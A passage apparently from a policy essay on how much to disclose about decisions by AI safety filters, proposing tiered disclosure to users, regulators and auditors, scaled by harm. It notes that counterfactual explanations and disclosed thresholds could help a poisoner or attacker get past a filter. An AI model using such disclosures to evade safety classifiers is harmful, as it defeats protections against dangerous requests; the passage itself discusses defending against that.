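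The explanation suggested in the Dun & Bradstreet case carries the same risk. Knowing which change would have led to a different result helps an honest customer, but it also shows a poisoner how to get past the filter.

The court's approach to trade secrets offers a way to handle this. Users could receive the category, the action, the part software played and the name of the company accountable for the decision. Regulators, courts and independent auditors could see the score, threshold and version number under a duty of confidentiality. Companies could also publish thresholds they have replaced, unless the detector is still in use and its new threshold is close to the old one.

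How much detail users get about a decision should depend on how harmful a miss would be, much as the threshold does. A company could reasonably tell a customer much more about a decision involving padlocks than one involving nerve agents, because one extra lock-picking answer does little damage, while even the precise category might help an attacker seeking nerve agents.
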